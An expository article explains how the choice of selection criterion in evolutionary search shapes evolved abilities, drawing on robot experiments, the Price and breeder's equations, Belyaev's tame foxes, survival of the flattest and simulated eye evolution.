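# How the choice of selection criterion in evolutionary search shapes the abilities that AI systems evolve

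## What is a selection criterion, and what does it act on?

Evolutionary search is a design method in which a computer program starts with a population of varied candidates, such as robot bodies, neural networks or pieces of software. The program tests them, keeps some, makes altered copies of those it kept, and repeats the process, often for hundreds or thousands of generations. The selection criterion determines which candidates reproduce. It may be an explicit score, survival in a simulated world, or victory over rivals. The designer picks the criterion and sets up the test, but nobody directly chooses the abilities that evolve, and they regularly surprise the people who ran the search.

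According to *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*, Alan Turing first proposed evolving machines in the 1950s. He thought that a machine able to adapt and learn might be too difficult for a person to design, but that mutation and selective reproduction could produce one. Experiments on autonomous robots began in the early 1990s. More recently, in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used the method to tune every parameter of large language models with billions of parameters, despite a widespread belief that it could not work at that size.

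*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand stories from the field, argues that evolution happens in any medium where replication, variation and selection occur together. In a computer, replication means copying a data structure in memory, and variation means randomly changing parts of the copy.

### The loop, with a walking robot

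For example, three numbers can describe a simulated robot with four identical legs: leg length, the angle through which the legs swing, and strides per second. These numbers are the genotype, the stored description that the program copies and alters. The simulator builds a robot from them, and the robot and the way it moves make up the phenotype. The designer wants a robot that walks, so they write a fitness function, a formula that gives each candidate a score. Here the score, or fitness, is the distance the robot covers in ten seconds. The values in the table are made up.

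| Generation | Robot | Leg length | Swing | Strides per second | What happens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 10 cm | 20° | 1.0 | shuffles | 0.6 m |
| 1 | B | 14 cm | 35° | 1.5 | strides out, then falls | 1.1 m |
| 1 | C | 8 cm | 40° | 2.0 | scurries | 1.4 m |
| 1 | D | 12 cm | 10° | 0.5 | barely moves | 0.1 m |
| 2 | B1, from B | 14 cm | 30° | 1.5 | strides out, stays up | 1.9 m |
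| 2 | B2, from B | 14 cm | 35° | 1.8 | falls sooner | 0.9 m |
| 2 | C1, from C | 8 cm | 40° | 2.4 | scurries faster | 1.7 m |
| 2 | C2, from C | 7 cm | 40° | 2.0 | scurries, shorter steps | 1.2 m |

The program begins with four random genotypes (the population) and lets each robot walk for ten seconds (evaluation). It keeps the two with the highest scores, B and C, and discards A and D (selection). It copies each survivor twice and changes one number at random in each copy (variation). The four copies form generation 2. The program tests them in the same way, and B1 and C1 become the next parents. The average score has risen from 0.8 to about 1.4 metres, although the program contains no instructions for how to walk. B1 leads because a random change reduced its swing from 35 to 30 degrees, which keeps it upright. The formula doesn't include balance, but selection still favours it because a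 robot that falls stops covering ground.

Real experiments run the same loop at a larger scale. In *Environmental influences on evolvable robots*, Miras, Ferrante and colleagues (2020) bred simulated robots, each built from up to 15 blocks, joints and sensors. A population held 100 robots and produced 50 offspring per generation for 100 generations, or 5,050 tests per run. The researchers repeated each condition 20 times.

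Their genotype was a set of rewriting rules, which describes a body less directly than a list of measurements would. The program applied the rules three times to grow a string of symbols, then used the string as building instructions. In their toy example, the rules "X becomes XY", "Y becomes Za" and "Z becomes XZ" turn a single X into XY, then XYZa, then XYZaXZa. One rule acts in several places, so a single mutated symbol can alter several parts of a body. Other symbols have no effect on the body, for instance because the part they specify would collide with one already there. The size of a change in the genotype is therefore a poor predictor of the size of the change in the robot.

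### Five things behind one result

The explanation "the robot walks because the designer selected for walking" conflates five things: the designer's intention, the fitness function, the selection rule that uses scores to choose parents, the test environment, and the available variation. When a search uses a written score, the fitness function is the selection criterion. Anyone who wants to predict or steer such a search has to ask how much the criterion determines what evolves, and how much the other four factors do.

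The designer's intention affects the search only through what the designer does with the other four. If the designer decides, after starting the program, that the robot should carry parcels, every entry in the table stays the same given the same random numbers. Only the designer's opinion of the result changes. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, describes the fitness function as a proxy for the intention: a credit model is scored on how accurately it classifies borrowers, while the lender wants efficient loans that respect the law and moral norms. Candidates that raise the score without the intended ability are common, and a body of research covers them.

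Changing the fitness function has the most obvious effect. If the robots are scored on metres per unit of energy, A's shuffle may beat C's scurry. The details of the formula matter too. Miras and colleagues wanted some of their robots to climb a slope, so they counted only speed along the uphill axis; otherwise a robot could have scored well by travelling sideways. They divided negative speeds by ten so that robots that tried to climb and slid back would score only slightly below those that merely avoided slipping. A robot that did not move at all received a fixed score of −0.1. Even with these precautions, the robots on the slope first evolved to be tiny and hardly move, and larger climbers appeared only later.

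Changing only the selection rule can change the outcome of a search. In the walking example, if the program had kept only the best robot, B would have left no offspring, and B1, the best robot of generation 2, would never have existed. Lalejini, Dolson and colleagues (2022) compared selection rules in *Artificial selection methods from evolutionary computing show promise for directed evolution*. They evolved computer programs to perform 22 small tasks in logic and arithmetic, running 50 separate populations of 1,000 programs for 55,000 generations under each rule. When the single program with the most passes became the parent of the whole next generation, one population in 50 produced a program that could do all 22 tasks. Under lexicase selection, 47 populations did. No population did when the rule was to keep the top tenth or to hold small random tournaments.

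Lexicase selection chooses parents without adding up their scores across tasks. For each parent, it shuffles the tasks, keeps only the candidates that do best on the first task, then keeps the best of those on the second, and so on until one is left. It reshuffles the tasks for the next parent. In *Lexicase Selection of Specialists*, Helmuth, Pantridge and Spector (2019) attributed the method's strength to its selection of candidates that are poor overall but excellent on some tasks. In one earlier run, 45 programs that solved the problem appeared in the same generation. All were children of one parent, whose total error was in the worst quarter of its own generation. When the researchers barred candidates with poor totals from becoming parents, lexicase selection performed worse. Its margin in the 22-task experiment doesn't establish a general ranking, though, because Lalejini and colleagues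 scored each task pass or fail, and they suspect that such coarse scores held back another selection rule they tried.

Miras and colleagues tested the effect of the environment almost directly, by using the same fitness function on two floors, one flat and one tilted by five degrees. On the flat floor, the robots became large and elongated, with few limbs, and mostly rolled. On the slope, they became smaller and better proportioned, grew more limbs, and rowed or dragged themselves upward at about a third of the speed. But the researchers add that they had tried several other environments, some very different, and the same type of robot had evolved in all of them. The tilted floor was the exception, so the result shows that the environment can redirect a search, but not that it usually does.

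The environment's influence can also depend on the criterion. In *Environmental Influence on the Evolution of Morphological Complexity in Machines*, Auerbach and Bongard (2014) evolved virtual organisms to travel as far as possible. Some evolved on plain high-friction ground, and others on slippery blocks of ice, where they had to reach into the gaps to push themselves along. The researchers then added a preference for simple bodies to the criterion, so that complexity lasted only where it helped. Under this combined criterion, the icy worlds tended to produce more complex bodies than the plain one.

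Selection can act only on the forms that variation produces. In the walking example, one number sets the length of all four legs, so a robot with longer hind legs cannot appear, whatever the score rewards. Usually the limit is less strict, and some forms appear often while others appear rarely. For example, an encoding called HyperNEAT, which lays out a robot's neural network to match the geometry of its body, has produced symmetric and coordinated gaits in four-legged robots, according to *Evolvability signatures of generative encodings* (2014).

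This kind of bias can be hard to distinguish from the effect of the score. Lehman and colleagues recount an experiment by Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici, who evolved the connections between two light sensors and two wheels on small robots. The textbook solution steers smoothly towards the light, but many evolved robots spun towards it in lopsided circles. Spinning was easy to find because a very large share of the possible genotypes produce it, while only a tiny share produce the delicate balance that the textbook solution needs. Spinning also kept working at high motor speeds and got stuck in corners less often. Both variation and the selection criterion therefore favoured spinning, and the experiment does not separate their effects.

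Earlier work by Miras and colleagues went further towards separating the effect of selection from the system's tendency to generate certain bodies. Their system tended to generate long, snake-like bodies even when nothing rewarded movement, and it produced snakes again when the researchers rewarded speed. When they rewarded limbs and diversity as well as speed, many-limbed robots evolved, but these moved less well than the snakes. The snake shape was therefore probably a real advantage on flat ground, as well as being easy to generate.

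### Scores and survival

Lehman and colleagues compare selecting programs with a written fitness function to breeding the fastest horses. Engineers usually use this kind of selection, called artificial selection, in which the criterion reflects a human goal. The other common choice imitates natural selection. Programs that can copy themselves compete for something scarce, such as processor time or storage space, and those that copy themselves faster leave more descendants. The designer sets no target, and "fitness" means the rate of reproduction, which researchers can measure but do not assign.

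Lalejini and colleagues also built a world of this kind. Each organism in it is a program of 100 instructions that copies itself one instruction at a time, with a 1 per cent chance of a wrong instruction at each step. The new copy lands in a random place in a space for 1,000 organisms and overwrites whatever was there, so fast copiers become more common. The designers still influenced which organisms spread, by making an organism that performs certain small calculations, such as doubling a number, run its code twice as fast. That rule is part of the environment, but it favours those organisms much as a score would.

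Some systems combine a written objective with selection by the environment. In embodied evolution, robots reproduce when they meet during their task, and a robot's behaviour affects how many partners it meets. *Embodied Evolution in Collective Robotics* (2017) therefore treats the environment, including opportunities for mating, as a source of selection pressure alongside the objective.

### One score, several mechanisms

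A score depends on what a candidate does during the test. The mechanism behind the behaviour affects the score only through that behaviour, so quite different mechanisms can earn the same score. Beer, Chiel and Gallagher (1999), in *Evolution and Analysis of Model CPGs for Walking*, evolved large populations of neural circuits for walking, each with three, four or five neurons. The best circuits shared some principles of operation but varied widely in their connections and in the settings of their neurons. The researchers explain that many settings produce the same neural activity, many patterns of activity produce the same movement, and many movements have the same fitness.

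Such hidden differences matter in the next generation, because variation alters the mechanism. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small neural networks that draw the same skull by computing the colour of every point from its position. One evolved on Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing parents from a set of 15. The researchers trained the other to reproduce the evolved picture. The two pictures are effectively identical, so the networks would tie on any test of the image, but their mutated offspring would look very different. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and altering a single connection can change the height of the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained network, the symmetry appears only at the output, and altering a connection distorts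 the picture.

This shouldn't be credited to evolution in general, because the visitors to Picbreeder pursued no fixed target, and Kumar and colleagues expect evolution towards a single fixed objective to produce similar disorder. Their evidence also comes from only a few pictures.

A score is likewise not a capability, which is something a system can do reliably across a stated range of conditions. Robot B1 covers 1.9 metres on the simulator's floor, but that figure does not measure how far it would travel on gravel. Helmuth and colleagues guarded against this problem by counting a program as a solution only if it passed every training case and then a larger set of cases not used in selection.

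### How training by gradients differs

Most neural networks are instead produced by gradient training, which works on a single system. It calculates whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the error, then moves all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it. Evolutionary search needs only a score for each candidate, so it can use criteria for which no such calculation is available. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), for example, the score depends on how a model's answer to a question relates to its answer to a separate question about its own knowledge. Standard gradient training treats the two questions as independent inputs and cannot calculate a gradient across them.

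Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, compared the two approaches on the same language model. The evolutionary method, called evolution strategies, made 30 slightly altered copies of the model at each step, scored them, and moved the original towards the alterations that had scored well:

new parameters = old parameters + α × average of (Zᵢ × εᵢ)

Here εᵢ is the random alteration in copy i, Zᵢ is that copy's score relative to the others, and α sets the step size. The evolved model beat the gradient-trained one on three of four tasks after 100 such steps, and on all four after 300.

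The researchers then trained the model on the four tasks in sequence, with 100 evolutionary steps for each, and tested it on two benchmarks outside the training. On general knowledge, the evolved model fell from 77.5 to 73.8 per cent, while the gradient-trained model rose to 78.3. On following instructions, the evolved model gained 2.2 points and the gradient-trained model lost 1.3. The evolved model's parameters also moved 94 times as far from their starting point as the gradient-trained model's. Hoy and colleagues attribute most of that distance to drift, which occurs because the random alterations do not quite cancel along directions that barely affect the score. The square of the distance grows with the number of parameters and the number of steps, and shrinks as the number of copies per step rises.

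## How does selecting for one trait change others?

Random drift can change parts of a system that barely affect the score, as it did in Hoy and colleagues' language model, but it has no preferred direction. Selection pushes an unscored trait in a particular direction whenever candidates with more of the trait leave more offspring, whether or not the trait helped them. Biologists worked out the mathematics of this effect for animals and plants, and the same equations apply to robots and programs. The most general of them is the Price equation.

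### The Price equation

A robot controller is a program that turns a robot's sensor readings into movement. In this example, which uses made-up numbers, two selection criteria give four controllers different numbers of offspring.

| Controller | Memory units | Offspring under criterion A | Offspring under criterion B |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Q | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| R | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| S | 2 | 4 | 1 |

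Criterion A might be success in mazes where the robot has to remember a signal, and criterion B might be reaction speed, which extra memory reduces. Neither criterion counts memory units. The four parents average one unit each. If every offspring is an exact copy of its parent, the eight offspring under A have 11 units in total, so mean memory rises by 0.375 to 1.375. Under B they have 5 units, so mean memory falls by 0.375 to 0.625.

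The Price equation yields the same figures from the association between memory and reproduction. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, derives it from definitions alone. Let z be a parent's trait value, and let w be its relative fitness, which is its number of offspring divided by the average number. Under A the average is 2, so the four values of w are 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 2. Let Δz be the difference between the parent's trait value and the average value among its offspring. Each parent contributes to the next generation in proportion to w, so:

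new mean = average of w × (z + Δz) = average of (w × z) + average of (w × Δz)

The change is this new mean minus the old one, the average of z. Relative fitness always averages 1, so the old mean also equals the average of w times the average of z. Subtracting that product from the average of (w × z) leaves the covariance of w and z, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. The result is the Price equation:

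change in mean = Cov(w, z) + average of (w × Δz)

The first term is the effect of selection. The second, the transmission term, is the effect of anything that makes offspring differ from their parents, such as mutation. Under A, the four values of w × z are 0, 0.5, 1 and 4. Their average is 1.375, and subtracting the old mean of 1 gives 0.375.

The covariance also equals the trait's variance times the slope of the best-fit straight line of relative fitness against the trait. Under A, the variance is 0.5 and the slope is 0.75. If all four controllers had one unit of memory, the variance would be zero, and selection could not change mean memory under any criterion. Gardner adds that the result is exact even when the line fits the data badly.

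The same covariance can have different causes. S may have won because of its memory, or because it also processes camera images better. Memory rises by 0.375 either way, as long as S's offspring inherit both traits. Luck can also produce a covariance, especially with only four controllers. Gardner excludes luck from the definition of selection by using a parent's expected number of offspring instead of the number it actually left.

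Now suppose that four of the eight offspring under A each lose one unit of memory through mutation, perhaps because a random change breaks a memory circuit more easily than it builds one. The selection term is still 0.375, but the average loss of half a unit per offspring makes the transmission term −0.5, so mean memory falls by 0.125 even though A favours memory.

The transmission term is an average over offspring, not parents. Suppose only S has a fragile circuit, and each of its offspring loses one unit. The average loss per parent is 0.25 units, but S produces half the offspring under A, so the transmission term is −0.5. Under B, S produces one offspring in eight, so the term is only −0.125. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012) gives an extreme case in which very sick individuals would pass on heavily altered traits if they reproduced, but they never do, so the alteration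 has no effect on the population.

The same work describes a second way to split the total change, which uses the offspring's trait values in the covariance and an unweighted average in the transmission term. For the fragile controller under A, the standard split gives +0.375 for selection and −0.5 for transmission, while the second gives +0.125 and −0.25. Both add up to −0.125, so the share of a change attributed to selection depends partly on which convention is used.

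The equation follows from definitions, so it is always true and predicts nothing by itself. Critics have compared it to a footballer's explanation that a team wins by scoring more goals than its opponents. Gardner replies that this explanation is useful to someone learning what the game is about, and that the equation likewise provides a general definition of selection. The equation identifies the quantity that matters to a designer, which is the covariance between reproduction and each trait in the current population, including traits that are not part of the criterion.

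### Fisher's theorem

The trait in the Price equation can be fitness itself, here meaning the rate of reproduction. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, works through the case in which each genotype has a fixed fitness f and there is no mutation. The transmission term disappears, leaving:

change in mean fitness = Var(f) / mean of f

A variance cannot be negative, so mean fitness cannot fall. This is a version of the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which Ronald Fisher published in 1930. Under criterion A, the four controllers' offspring numbers have a mean of 2 and a variance of 1.5. If the offspring inherit their parents' rates of reproduction, mean fitness rises by 0.75, to 2.75.

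In this example, mean fitness rises towards 4, the rate that S had at the start, and then stops, so the theorem does not guarantee open-ended improvement. With appreciable mutation, mean fitness may not even rise steadily. Harris expects most mutations in living things to reduce fitness, so that a population settles where losses from mutation cancel gains from selection.

*The Price Equation Program* derives a result analogous to the theorem, but only for the part of the change in fitness that natural selection causes and offspring inherit. Mean fitness may still fall overall if, for example, the environment deteriorates. *The purpose of adaptation* treats the theorem as a formal basis for regarding organisms as if their purpose were to maximise fitness, but adds that they need not fully achieve it. The theorem also does not connect fitness with what a designer wants. Under criterion B, mean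 fitness rises by the same 0.75 while memory declines.

### The breeder's equation

The Price equation describes a change after the offspring exist. To predict a change, breeders add assumptions about inheritance. For a single trait, the breeder's equation is R = h²S, where S is how far the selected parents exceed the population average, R is how far their offspring exceed it, and h² is the heritability. *Linking quantitative genetics with community-level performance* defines heritability as the trait's additive genetic variance divided by its total variance. Additive variance comes from genetic effects that add together.

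The version for several traits, also called the Lande equation, is:

response = G × β

*Exact expressions and numerical evaluation of average evolvability measures* (Watanabe, 2023) defines β as a list of selection gradients, one per trait. Each gradient measures how strongly relative fitness depends on its trait when the other traits stay constant. G is a table of the traits' genetic variances and covariances. A positive covariance between two traits means that individuals with genes for more of one tend to have genes for more of the other.

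For example, let the two traits be a robot's speed and its energy use, in units that make both variances 1, with a covariance of 0.6. The criterion rewards speed and ignores energy use, so β = (0.5, 0). The forecast changes are:

speed: 1 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.5

energy use: 0.6 × 0.5 + 1 × 0 = 0.3

The rise in energy use is a correlated response, a change in one trait caused by selection on another that offspring tend to inherit with it. To keep energy use constant, the designer has to select against it with β = (0.5, −0.3). The gain in speed then drops to 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.32, a loss of 36 per cent. With a covariance of 0.9, the gain would be only 0.095. With a covariance of 1, speed could not rise unless energy use rose too. The imaginary robot is at this limit because one number sets the length of all four legs.

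*Floral signals evolve in a predictable way under artificial and pollinator selection* divides each trait's response into a direct part, from selection on the trait itself, and an indirect part, from selection on the other traits. When the designer holds energy use constant, its direct response of −0.3 and indirect response of +0.3 cancel, so a trait can be under strong selection and not change. *Analysis of historical selection in winter wheat* runs the calculation backwards, solving for β from changes that had already occurred to separate direct from indirect selection in the crop's past.

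### Foxes bred for tameness

In 1959, the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began an experiment in Siberia on correlated responses. He suspected that selection for tameness had produced many traits that domestic animals share, such as white patches, floppy ears and longer breeding seasons. *Early Canid Domestication* (Trut, 1999) gives a first-hand account. Belyaev started with 30 male and 100 female silver foxes, mostly from a fur farm in Estonia. Experimenters offered pups food by hand while trying to stroke them, repeated the test monthly, and bred only the tamest. In later years, about 5 per cent of males and 20 per cent of females reproduced. The researchers did not train the foxes, so that any increase in tameness would come from inheritance.

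By the sixth generation, the team had to add a top category, the "domesticated elite", for foxes that whimpered for attention and licked people. It included 18 per cent of pups in the tenth generation and 35 per cent in the twentieth, and 70 to 80 per cent of the selected foxes by 1999. Trut's group estimated that genes account for about 35 per cent of the variation in the foxes' defensive reactions to people. If all of that genetic variation is additive, the breeder's equation implies that parents one unit tamer than average have pups about 0.35 units tamer than average.

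Several unselected traits also changed. The level of stress hormones in the foxes' blood dropped to slightly over half that of a comparison group after 12 generations, and halved again after 28 to 30. The foxes matured about a month earlier and had one more pup per litter on average. White patches first appeared in the eighth to tenth generations, followed by floppy ears and curled tails. Most of the new physical traits remained rare, with frequencies ranging from a few foxes per 100 to a few per 10,000.

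Belyaev's explanation was that genes regulating hormones and brain chemistry influence both behaviour and the body's development, so selecting for calm behaviour would also alter the timing of growth. Trut and a colleague found that a gene called Star makes the embryonic cells that later produce pigment migrate to certain areas of skin about two days late. The delay may kill these cells and leave a white patch.

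The experiment began with farm foxes, although popular accounts often claim that it turned wild foxes into dog-like animals in ten generations. *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) traced the foxes to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where breeders had kept foxes since the 1880s. Those breeders had deliberately selected for white markings, and their foxes were unusually friendly and occasionally had floppy ears. DNA evidence in *Missing history of a modern domesticate* (Rando, Alexander and colleagues, 2024), co-written by Trut, supports this history. The study found only North American maternal lineages in 369 farm foxes, most of them consistent with eastern Canadian ancestry. Trut had acknowledged in her own account that the founders were farm animals and already tamer than wild foxes.

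Lord and colleagues also set three conditions for attributing a trait to selection for tameness. The trait must appear or quickly become more common when the selection starts, it must be significantly more common in the selected population, and tamer individuals within that population must be more likely to have it. They found no trait in the foxes that met all three. White patches occurred in 12 per cent of selected foxes and 1 per cent of unselected ones, and curled tails in 9 and 1 per cent. Ears that stayed floppy beyond three weeks of age were about equally rare in both groups, at 0.23 and 0.17 per cent.

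The Canadian history rules out the claim that selection for tameness created the white patches, but it doesn't rule out a correlated response, which acts on existing variation. The lack of data on individuals is a more serious gap, because the third condition requires evidence that tameness and the other trait covary. Without that evidence, the higher frequencies could be due to drift in a small population, or to the experimenters, who could see the traits and may have unconsciously favoured foxes that had them. In rats bred for tameness, white spotting and tame behaviour are not inherited together. *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* notes, however, that the Siberian team periodically brought in foxes from other farms to prevent drift.

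The evidence for a link with reproduction is better. An early study from the experiment reported that less fearful foxes bred earlier, and that those that became more fearful with age stopped breeding early. Lord and colleagues suggest that this follows directly from reduced fear, because chronic stress limits reproduction in captivity.

Researchers still dispute whether domestic animals in general share a set of traits. *Defining the Domestication Syndrome* accepts some of the points about the foxes' origins but argues that the conditions are too restrictive and exclude nearly universal features of domestic animals. Lord, Larson and Karlsson reply in *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome* that tameness is the only trait clearly common to all of them, and that it is part of the definition of a domestic animal.

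In *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome*, Gleeson and Wilson (2023) accept that domestic animals share some changes but attribute them to new selection pressures in captivity, such as changes in food, predators and the way males compete for mates. In terms of the breeder's equation, Belyaev's explanation relies on the covariances in G, while theirs relies on several non-zero entries in β.

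In *Selection for tameness alters play-like behaviour in red junglefowl*, Oscarsson, Gjøen and Jensen (2025) studied the wild ancestor of the chicken after 14 generations of selection for high or low fear of humans. The less fearful birds grew faster and had smaller brains. Their chicks played more overall, with more object play and less social play. These differences match those between domestic chickens and junglefowl. Selection for tameness reproduced much of the domestic pattern but not all of it, since the less fearful chicks also ran and flapped their wings more, while domestic chicks do both less than junglefowl.

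### Survival of the flattest

Selection can also favour candidates whose offspring perform well despite random mutations, a trait that a single test does not measure. Two candidates with equal scores may differ greatly in this trait, as the two skull-drawing networks did. Over many generations, a lineage with a lower top score can even displace one with a higher top score, because more of its offspring still perform well. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest".

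The name comes from picturing genotypes as positions on a map and fitness as height. A tall, narrow peak represents a very fit genotype that small changes ruin, and a low, broad peak represents a less fit one that tolerates them. Harris gives a formula for the long-run growth of a population around one peak:

λ = f_max × [2 / (2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν))]^(d/2)

Here λ is the factor by which the population multiplies each generation once it has settled around the peak, f_max is the fitness at the top of the peak, and d is the number of dimensions in which genotypes vary. ν equals σ²/s², where σ is the typical size of a mutation in each dimension and s is the width of the peak. Without mutation, ν is zero, the bracket equals 1, and the population multiplies by f_max each generation. Larger mutations or a narrower peak shrink the bracket.

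In two dimensions, a peak of height 10 with ν = 1 gives a bracket of about 0.38 and a growth factor of about 3.8. A peak of height 6 with ν = 0.1, roughly three times as wide, gives a bracket of 0.73 and a growth factor of about 4.4. Selection favors the lower peak because mutation scatters many members of the population on the narrow peak onto its low slopes.

Which peak wins depends on the number of dimensions and the variance of mutation. With one dimension, the tall peak would win, with a growth factor of 6.2 against 5.1 for the broad peak. With ten, the tall peak's growth factor would be below 0.1, against 1.2 for the broad peak, because mutations can do damage in each extra dimension. In the two-dimensional case, reducing the variance of mutation to a tenth would reverse the result, and the tall peak would win by about 7.3 to 5.4. The rate and size of mutation therefore help to determine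 which abilities persist, even when the selection criterion stays the same.

Harris cites experiments on virus evolution as confirming the effect. The formula assumes that peaks are smooth and rounded and that mutations are equally likely in every direction. Comparing two peaks this way also assumes that they are too far apart for mutation to move offspring from one to the other. Harris thinks such mutation poorly describes AI systems that design their own successors, and develops a different model for them.

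### Why the forecasts are short-range

To forecast with the breeder's equation, a researcher has to know how much each trait varies in the current population, how the traits vary together, and how reproduction depends on each of them. *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits* describes the assumptions such forecasts usually make about genotypes, which are that many genes contribute to each trait and that trait values follow a bell curve. Houchmandzadeh (2013), in *An Alternative to the Breeder's and Lande's Equations*, points out that the single-trait version depends strongly on a bell curve of parental genotypes, which nobody can observe in living populations. In a computer, the researcher can inspect every genotype, but the genotypes in a population descended from a few recently selected parents may be far from a bell curve.

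Even good measurements soon go out of date. According to *A Model for the Generation and Transmission of Variations in Evolution* (2013), trait averages alone are not enough to apply the Price equation repeatedly, because each new step requires the full distribution of traits. For example, if the four controllers copy themselves exactly and their descendants keep the same numbers of offspring under criterion A, mean memory rises by 0.375 in the first generation, 0.31 in the second and 0.17 in the third. The first figure does not determine the later two, which depend on how many copies of each controller remain. The gains shrink as copies of S take over.

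Researchers can project further ahead by making extra assumptions. *Unidirectional response to bidirectional selection on body size II. Quantitative genetics* applied the equation once per generation, adding a random shift each time to represent drift in a population with an effective size of about 25. The researchers had selected for both larger and smaller body size, but the animals' size changed in only one direction. The basic equation does not predict this, because reversing every entry in β reverses the predicted response.

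A new ability is harder to forecast than a change in an existing trait. If no candidate has the ability, its variance and covariances with other traits are zero, so the breeder's equation predicts no change in it under any criterion. The first example has to come from mutation, and the transmission term includes only mutation's average effect. If one offspring in a thousand gains a unit of memory while half the offspring lose one, the average change is −0.499, close to the −0.5 it would be without the gain.

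The descendants of that rare offspring may still take over the population. Suppose a controller with three units of memory could store a whole sequence of turns and solve mazes that the other controllers cannot. Measurements on P, Q, R and S would not reveal this, because none of them has more than two units. To find out, the designer would have to build and test such a controller, or run the search until one appeared.

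## Do different tasks evolve different abilities from the same start?

A designer can test how a task shapes abilities by running a search twice with the same starting candidates, genotype, selection rule and source of variation, and changing only the task. A consistent difference between the runs then comes from the task. Living animals don't allow this comparison, because they use their senses for several tasks at once. Tiwary, Young and colleagues (2025), in *What if eye...?*, give the example of the honeybee, whose compound eyes have about 5,000 receptors. A bee uses them to keep its distance from obstacles and to make out the movements of other bees, so it is hard to tell which demand shaped which feature.

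### Eyes for a maze and eyes for finding food

The researchers, from MIT, Lund University and elsewhere, simulated agents, each a small sphere that controls its own speed and direction, and let their eyes evolve. The outer loop of the program is an evolutionary search over genes for the number of eyes, their position, and the number of light sensors in each. Each generation has 16 agents. The inner loop builds each agent and trains its neural network from scratch by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions and adjusts its network to earn more reward. After up to a million training steps, the program tests the agent six times and uses the average score as its fitness. The outer loop then shifts the next generation's genes towards those of the agents that scored well.

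Offspring inherit genes but nothing their parents learned, so an eye design spreads only if newly trained networks keep learning to use it. MIT Media Lab's *Why have so many different eyes evolved* quotes Lauren Sumner-Rooney, an evolutionary biologist outside the project, as saying that older models simulated vision in isolation from other abilities.

In the navigation task, an agent earns reward for moving quickly through a maze and loses reward for hitting walls. In the detection task, the agent is in an open space with three spheres that differ only in the rotation of a fine pattern. One sphere represents food and the others poison. In the fitness test, reaching the food adds 10 points and touching poison subtracts 10. Both searches started from an agent that had one eye with a single sensor and a 45-degree field of view. The researchers ran each search five times with different random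 seeds.

The navigation agents first evolved many single-sensor eyes around the body. From about generation 15, many had fewer eyes with more sensors in each, and the population settled on seven widely spaced eyes with four sensors each. The detection agents evolved two forward-facing eyes, each with a 15-by-15 grid of sensors. The navigators used 28 sensors in total and the detectors 450, although neither fitness function includes a term for eyes.

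Because the maze is essentially two-dimensional, the researchers let navigation eyes add sensors only in a horizontal row, which ruled out a square grid from the start. That rule does not explain why the rows stopped at four sensors while the detection grids reached a width of 15, or why the number and position of the eyes differed. The exact counts are less certain than the contrast. In an earlier preprint, Tiwary and colleagues described agents that started with a 100-degree field of view as having eight eyes with five sensors each in the text, but ten eyes with four each in a caption.

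With five runs per task, the experiment is good evidence that the task, rather than luck, caused the difference within the simulation. "Task" here includes both the fitness function and the surroundings. The researchers replaced the maze with an open space when they changed the fitness function, so the comparison does not separate the effects of the two changes.

The simulation also cannot establish that animals' eyes diverged for the same reason. The researchers wrote a genotype that could describe both kinds of eyes, made every agent symmetrical, and spaced the eyes evenly around its equator. "These constraints drive the design process," Tiwary says of such limits in MIT's *A “scientific sandbox” lets researchers explore the evolution of vision systems*. The navigators' eyes resemble those of strepsipterans, a group of insects, more than ordinary compound eyes, which have one receptor channel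 per unit. Tiwary and colleagues think ordinary compound eyes lost out because the simulation omits effects that probably favour them in nature, such as how neurons pool signals and how units pack together.

### When lenses evolved

Natural selection acts on eyes through the behaviour they guide. Nilsson (2009), in *The evolution of eyes and visually guided behaviour*, therefore proposed that eyes evolved as animals took on a sequence of visual tasks, with four key innovations, the last of which was focusing optics. The second experiment in the simulation study, which Nilsson also co-authored, tests this last step.

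The experiment started with the two-eyed detection agents and kept the number and position of their eyes fixed. At first, only the size of the pupil could change. Narrowing the pupil sharpens the image but lets in less light. Halving its radius cuts the light to a quarter, while the noise in the sensors stays the same. Over the generations, the pupils shrank until the eyes were almost pinholes, and then fitness levelled off.

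After 30 generations, the researchers started a second branch in which the eyes could also evolve an optical element. Its genes were a 4-by-4 grid of numbers that set its shape and a refractive index that set how strongly it bent light. The first shapes were random, and performance dropped. Between generations 30 and 50, the elements became slightly convex. After generation 50, they became focusing lenses, and the pupils stayed fairly wide, which gave the agents a sharp, bright image. By generation 130, the agents with lenses had evolved reliable ways to find food, while those without lenses found it only by chance.

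The fitness function did not reward lenses or sharp images, so lenses must have spread because they helped agents tell food from poison. But the researchers supplied an element that could become a lens and chose when it became available. The experiment supports the claim that selection on behaviour can shape a lens once suitable material exists. It does not test how such material first arose, and its generation counts are not estimates of how long lenses took to evolve in animals.

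### Sharp eyes and large networks

Across animal species, larger eyes tend to go with larger brains. Tiwary and colleagues investigated a possible reason by setting the agents' visual acuity and network size themselves, instead of letting them evolve, and training agents with many combinations of the two. Where acuity was sufficient, performance grew with the number of network parameters, N, roughly as follows:

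navigation: N^0.69

detection: N^0.74

tracking moving targets: N^0.59

On the detection task, doubling the network's size would therefore multiply performance by about 1.67, if acuity also increased. With poor acuity, performance soon reached a ceiling, because a larger network cannot recover detail that the sensors did not capture. Detection required the sharpest vision of the three tasks. In tracking, a memory of earlier images partly compensated for a small network. The preprint gave exponents of 0.85, 0.85 and 0.43, so the exact scaling is less certain than the finding that acuity limits the value of a larger network.

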